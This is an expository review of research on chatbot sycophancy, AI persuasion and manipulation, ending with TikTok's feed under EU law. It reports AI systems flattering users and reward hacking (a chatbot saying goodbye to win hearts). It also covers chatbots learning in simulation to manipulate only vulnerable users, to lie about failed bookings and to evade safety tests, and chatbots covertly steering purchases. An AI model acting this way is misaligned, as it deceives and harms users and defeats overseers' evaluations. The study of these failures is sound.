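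## Chatbots trained on users' approval

Recommenders mostly learn from what people do, but a chatbot can also learn from what people say they like. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating records how someone feels just after reading an answer, and people tend to enjoy agreement and praise. Training on ratings can therefore increase sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. So training on stated preferences doesn't necessarily remedy the faults of feeds that rely on clicks and viewing time.

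### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case is an update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

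ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In it, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI explained that it first fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals rate them on matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely.

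The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

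OpenAI's tests missed the update's sycophancy partly because none of the tests required for release measured it. The company also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it, but this was weak evidence that it wasn't sycophantic, because the trial measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

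Afterwards, the company said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics looked good. It planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery that people soon regret, though it can also reward a system for changing what satisfies them.

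### How ratings reward flattery

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should quit his job to sell handmade lamps. A frank answer goes through the costs, and a flattering one calls him brave. The company's main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. A separate model, trained on past ratings, predicts a 50% chance of a thumbs-up for the frank answer and 80% for the flattering one. The total reward is the main score plus a weight times the predicted chance.

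| Answer | Main score | Chance of a thumbs-up | Total if ratings weigh 0.5 | Total if ratings weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Training makes the flattering answer more likely when the weight is above about 0.67. This can happen even if nobody wants a flatterer and every rating is sincere. The man rates the answer before he finds out whether the lamps sell, so his rating doesn't reflect the harm done by bad advice.

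Ratings can favour dependence in a similar way. A person who comes back every night for reassurance can rate hundreds of answers, while someone who gets good advice once and solves the problem may rate only one. Unless the company corrects for this, the first person has far more influence on the next version of the chatbot. A company could also reward dependence directly by training on whether people return.

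In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested training on approval with real users of Meta's chatbot. They measured approval by heart reactions, which users gave to about one answer in a thousand, partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot on these predictions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

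| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may write many. The smaller increase could therefore be due to chance, though the larger one probably isn't.

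The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. It had also learned that people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, in one case turn after turn. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The goodbyes also show that training on approval doesn't always encourage longer use. Follow-up questions can keep people talking, but both trained versions asked about half as many as the original.

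### Flattering only the users who reward it

A chatbot that flattered everyone would annoy many people, and their ratings would discourage the flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that a chatbot can avoid this by treating users differently. The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the good and bad ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

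The experiments covered four situations. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use, when users seeking therapy wanted that encouragement. It was claiming to have booked trips, although the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. It was also leaving out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and agreeing with extreme political views when users' questions revealed them.

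In those tests every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, so the researchers varied the share of users who did. Each simulated patient had a short background suggesting either that they were gullible and over-dependent or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of patients were open to influence, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The same thing happened when the backgrounds differed in ways other than gullibility.

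Simple arithmetic shows why the majority didn't prevent this. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients add a point for encouragement and subtract a point for good advice, while the other 980 do the opposite.

- Good advice for everyone earns 980 − 20 = 960.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 20 − 980 = −960.
- Encouragement for the 20 and good advice for the rest earns 1,000.

Suppose a chatbot is trained on the approval of 1,000 patients, of whom 980 reward good advice and 20 reward bad advice. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, it earns the most approval by giving everyone good advice. Once it can tell them apart, the ratings from the 980 no longer influence how it treats the 20.

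Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem had shrunk. The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

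Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change in behaviour. When only 2% of patients were open to influence, the trained therapy model scored no differently from the original. A general test can easily miss behaviour that appears only with certain people.

The obvious weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided how simulated users would react, and they admit that the setting in which users asked for advice on harmful choices was unrealistic. They argue that only a small minority of real users would need to react this way. That is a fair point, but a chatbot would also have to recognize those users from what they write and gain enough reward from them to overcome its other training. An experiment like Meta's, which reported results only for users as a whole, wouldn't show whether this happens.

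### How much ratings are to blame

Researchers have recently questioned whether human approval is the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from example answers, and then learns which of two answers people or other models prefer. The table gives averages across the three models on three tests. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

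| Test | After text prediction | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers used in training appear to matter more, at least for protecting the user's self-image. In one model, siding with the user rose by another 12 points during a final training stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, so approval can't have directly caused that increase.

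This is good evidence that preference training doesn't cause all sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o update, because none of the three models learned from its users' thumbs-up ratings. Developers also often take example answers from existing chatbots, which may have learned to please people. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes conflicting evidence about the first stage, in which models are trained only to predict text. Sycophancy was found in some models at this stage, but the finding did not hold for OpenAI's models.

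*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people reward agreement by looking at which answers they chose in three collections of human judgments. Paid workers for Anthropic chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, and 1.5 points in a collection designed to represent people from five countries.

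These gaps are small, and much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when Chatbot Arena's users made moral or personal claims that the researchers' software judged invalid, the gap was 23.4 points. In the five-country collection, the same gap was −2.3 points, meaning people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters are the most like people pressing thumbs-up in an app, so a company has more reason for caution than the overall averages suggest.

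Replacing human raters with software doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an automated judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the judge's instructions played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, but not how often.

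### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots endorse users' actions and how this affects users. They reported that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which matches the average of three results. For general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases where the community had not. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts.

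The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned, so any disagreement with the community counted against the model. For the other two sets, they counted only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which left a median of 885 answers per model from 3,027 requests for advice. The tests ended in August 2025, so the models are now old. Still, siding with the writer in half of the Reddit disputes is a lot for an adviser that people consult for an outside opinion.

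The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterwards, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

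| Flattering reply compared with critical reply | Imagined disputes | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

People discussing their own conflict were less willing to make amends after talking with the flattering chatbot (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.22). They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who received flattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received critical ones. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not noticeably weaken its effect on their judgment.

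The experiments show that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see a quarrel, but not how much of the difference comes from flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one that, according to their 2025 preprint, was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. They acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that participants often took neutral replies as approval.

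The evidence of harm is clearest in the imagined disputes, where outsiders agreed that the person was in the wrong. The real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for, and the critical chatbot would have been the one that misled them. The evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title is also thin, because the researchers asked people whether they would use the chatbot again but didn't track whether they did.

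### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic or had ties to other AI safety groups. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user.

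One version of Claude removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. For value judgments and actions, the rating depended on how much the user handed over to Claude. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary. The last column applies them to 100 million conversations, the number Sharma and colleagues assume a large chatbot has each day.

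| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | About 76,000 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

The table counts conversations, and one person in a crisis may have dozens of them. The rows can't be added together because one conversation can belong to several. The severe rates are also sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the first row. In checks, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of human ratings, so it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. However, the study looked at each conversation separately, so it could miss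 influence that built up over weeks.

In most of the belief cases, Claude validated what users already thought, with words like "CONFIRMED", rather than inventing facts. Some users built up stories of persecution over dozens of exchanges. Others asked for complete messages to send to a partner or relative, and a few later wrote that they regretted sending them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for these verdicts and messages. This is what one would expect from a system that has learned to give people what they approve of, and it does not fit the idea of hidden manipulation well.

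The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. That was almost guaranteed, because the signs the researchers looked for included expressions of regret. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. Approval is least useful as a warning in these cases, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

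A comparison of ratings can't show what the same users would have thought of a better answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's preference models. These models predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use the predictions as a reward in training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. A reward trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness evidently neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

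### Telling support from flattery

The people in these studies often felt that the chatbot had helped them. Meta's users gave more hearts in conversations about relationships, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the flattering chatbot fair and honest. Some users do object to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which collects users' comments, describes people who now use chatbots only for practical tasks, and quotes one who wrote that lonely people begin to accept the flattery. Feeling better after a conversation is a real benefit, and a lonely person may have few other ways to get it. But users' satisfaction isn't enough evidence that the advice was good, because flattery also produces it.

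Not all agreement is sycophantic. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister humiliated her at dinner, and that she was therefore right to read her sister's private messages. The chatbot can sympathize with the humiliation without endorsing the snooping. Some tests would still count the sympathy as sycophancy. The self-image test that Yang and colleagues used, for example, treats emotional validation as one sign of sycophancy, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that 78% of the answers were bad.

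Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement using software that first labels the user's claim as, for instance, valid, invalid, contested or a matter of personal experience. The software then rates the chatbot's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and counts agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples. This method is better than simply counting agreement, though someone still has to decide which moral claims are invalid.

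The choice of test also affects whether sycophancy appears to be falling. Anthropic said in January 2026 that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of models to the next, but gave no figures. Training made the open models that Yang and colleagues tested less likely to give up correct answers under pressure, but more likely to side with users' opinions.

Tests that leave out personal information can also understate how much a chatbot flatters the users it has the most information about. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse.

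## Experiments on persuasion by AI assistants

A chatbot that flatters its users mostly confirms what they already think. But a campaign or company could instruct a chatbot to change people's minds or sell them something. Researchers have tested both uses in randomized experiments, the largest with tens of thousands of participants.

### Arguing about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. The study covered 19 models and 707 statements, balanced between left and right. Participants needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven exchanges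 and nine minutes.

Across versions of the chatbot, people who talked with it moved an average of 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then tested what made the models more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
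| Picking the most promising of 12 or more draft replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 or more draft replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Information about the user | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each draft reply would shift someone's opinion, then used it to pick the best draft. This raised the effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a model about as persuasive as a leading company's product at the time.

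Size mattered less among commercial models, which each developer had trained further in its own way. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers' estimates imply that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less, 3.2 points.

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people worry about messages that target individual weaknesses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the chatbots in the UK study had at most a participant's initial opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. Neither study tested an assistant with far more information, such as a year of someone's conversations.

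Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues found one in their much larger UK study. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved participants 3.6 points more than that. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for real candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had about 2,300 participants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 2 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, voters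 who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had firmer opinions about two very familiar candidates, but the experiments can't confirm that.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the influence was not hidden. But the chatbots' accuracy varied with the side they argued for. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to be truthful.

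### More facts, less accuracy

Chatbots in the UK study were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Instructions to use storytelling or appeal to the user's moral values were less effective, and some worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

The most persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, using software they had validated against professional fact-checkers. But telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining all the most effective features would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Such chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation,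 of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without reducing persuasiveness. A developer could therefore probably make a persuasive chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive, but someone who cares only about persuasion has no reason to do so.

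Earlier evidence that the number of claims matters was mostly correlational. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against people and then slowed the models down. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win £1,000. The coached debaters had also practised against the AI that beat them.

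| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also found the slower AI less enjoyable and less understanding, so its lead may not have come entirely from facts. But the largest drops were in their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned.

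Much of this was rational persuasion, since the chatbots argued openly from facts, but the participants largely couldn't evaluate what they were told. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Klenk describes manipulation as indifference to reasons. By that account, a system that chooses each reply only for its predicted effect on opinion could manipulate people using only true claims.

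### Suggestions that lean one way

Writing assistants can influence people without appearing to argue. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what the participants wrote, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions the participants gave in a survey afterwards.

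*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. That is more than a tenth of the scale's full range, so the effect may be about as large as that of a conversation with a chatbot that openly argues.

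People who accepted none of the suggestions also changed their views, so they can't merely have been defending words that the software had put in their posts. The suggestions had more effect than the same sort of argument presented as ordinary text, perhaps because people read them while working out what they thought.

Most participants didn't notice the bias or realize that their opinions had changed. Warning people about the bias before they wrote didn't protect them, and neither did telling them afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. A user who has been warned that an assistant may be biased still doesn't know which suggestions to distrust, or what she would have thought without them.

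The influence in these writing experiments is much closer to manipulation than the political debates were. It was intentional, since the researchers designed it, and people were mostly unaware of it, so it meets two of the conditions that Susser and colleagues set. A commercial assistant might have a similar bias by accident, though, and then intent would be as hard to settle as it is for feeds. The experiments measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and they don't show how biased the assistants on the market are.

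### Selling books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer a purchase. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

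| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

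Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these participants account for most of the low scores. Even with the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22% reported any bias.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself on how often people chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large one. The models rarely invented facts about the books. They praised the sponsored books and described the others briefly, with warnings. Playing down the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did, but the experiment left the choice of tactics to the models, so it can't establish how much each tactic contributed.

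Salvi and colleagues found that labels did not significantly reduce the effect. However, the standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1 in the share of participants choosing a sponsored book. The unlabelled and labelled versions also ran a few weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

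The researchers also offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had created real conviction. Another possible explanation is that most people didn't much want any of the books, since about two-thirds preferred a dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average. People who barely mind which book they get are easy to steer, whereas someone choosing a mortgage might be harder to persuade. But a real advertiser could promote products a customer was already inclined to buy, rather than picking them at random.

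The version that hid its purpose counts as manipulation on almost any account, since it covertly exploited people's trust in what looked like impartial advice. The labelled version is harder to classify because it disclosed which books were sponsored but not that it was underselling the rest. When the researchers revealed everything afterwards, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the one that had seen the labels. This suggests that the labels left out something people would have wanted to know.

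### Advertising in assistants by late 2026

These results matter more now that major assistants carry advertising. OpenAI's advertising programme covers 89 countries and had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion by 31 August, according to *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026). The ads appear to users of ChatGPT's free and low-cost versions, the group studied in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026). In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a prompt, according to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026).

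Google already shows ads in its AI search answers. *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) describes counts of these ads across five shopping categories. Google also plans to bring ads to its Gemini app, where it would use conversations to identify what people might want to buy, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

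OpenAI uses one system to write ChatGPT's answers and another to choose the ads. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a specially trained language model reads the chat and selects candidate ads. An auction then helps decide which ad appears (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). If this separation holds, ChatGPT's ads are more like the experiment's sponsored placements, which had little effect, than like its persuasive chatbot. The 61% figure would then be a poor guide to what ChatGPT does now.

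Ads kept separate from the answers can still do harm. Conversations with an assistant reveal what someone is worried about and how close she is to a decision, so an ad can appear when she is most receptive. The book experiment promoted products at random, so it didn't test this. As with feeds, a company that kept whichever version of its chatbot earned more could also drift towards favouring advertisers, even if the system that writes the answers never saw an ad. Outsiders would struggle to detect this drift without the company's records.

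### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's evaluation of its Gemini 3 Pro model, is the most direct attempt to separate manipulation from other persuasion. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The researchers took separate measurements of how often the model used manipulative techniques and whether people changed their minds or behaviour.

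The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of the participants who talked to Gemini, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. For the rest, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

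The researchers looked for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, vilifying other people and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. If each reply were independent, about 84% and 37% of people, respectively, would meet at least one technique over five replies, the minimum length of a conversation. The comparison is therefore between a higher and a lower level of manipulation.

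| Topic | Gemini compared with cards | Gemini told to manipulate compared with Gemini not told to |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effective on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | More effective on three of four measures | Strengthened more people's existing views; otherwise no clear difference |
| Health | Mixed, and sometimes less effective | Reversed more people's views |

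Only the last column tests manipulation, because the comparison with cards also includes the effects of honest argument and of having a conversation at all. Extra manipulation sometimes worked, but often made no detectable difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while vilifying others and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct the correlations for the number of techniques tested.

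A safety test that only counts manipulative replies would therefore poorly predict how many people a model will influence, but counting them is still worthwhile. If manipulation wrongs people by undermining their ability to decide for themselves, as Susser and colleagues argue, then failed attempts are objectionable too. A test that only measured whether people changed their minds would miss those attempts, and it would treat persuasion by good arguments as dangerous.

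Results in India differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants, for instance, were more likely to commit money on health and policy questions even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. Most persuasion experiments use British or American participants, so their effect sizes may not apply elsewhere. The evaluation left out companionship and mental health, where people may be most vulnerable to a chatbot.

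### From paid participants to the public

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people may discuss a policy with a stranger or a machine for that long without being paid, especially those with little interest in politics.

The effects also fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be chance. If one adult in fifty had such a conversation with the AI, the shift in average opinion would be about a quarter of a point at first and 0.04 points ten months later. However, a campaign that reached people in the last week before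 an election would benefit from the larger effect. Nobody knows what effect regular conversations over several years would have.

A short-lived effect can also matter when someone acts immediately. In the same study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity would have kept the original donations.

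The shortage of attention matters less for writing and shopping assistants. People using them have chosen to write or buy something, and a slanted suggestion can influence them during that task without their agreeing to a political discussion.

These experiments also differ from ordinary life in that each participant heard from only one persuader, whereas voters and shoppers usually hear from several. If two campaigns with equally good chatbots reached the same voters, much of their influence might cancel out. It wouldn't if only one side could afford the best system, or if the company that built it decided which positions it would argue for. Someone using a writing assistant also normally sees suggestions from only that assistant, with no other arguing the opposite side.

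## TikTok's feed and the EU's Digital Services Act

TikTok's main feed, For You, affects how long people watch and what they watch next. Unlike the persuasive chatbots, which were instructed to change people's opinions, it has no position to argue for. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced preliminary findings that the feed breaks EU law by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender.

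### How the feed holds attention

TikTok's For You feed plays one video at a time, mostly from people the user doesn't know. According to the European Commission, the algorithm chooses the next videos using signs of engagement such as watching and liking (*EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Liking a video is deliberate, but every video produces a viewing time even if the user never presses anything. Writing for Amnesty International in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) says TikTok takes pride in tailoring the feed to each user within minutes.

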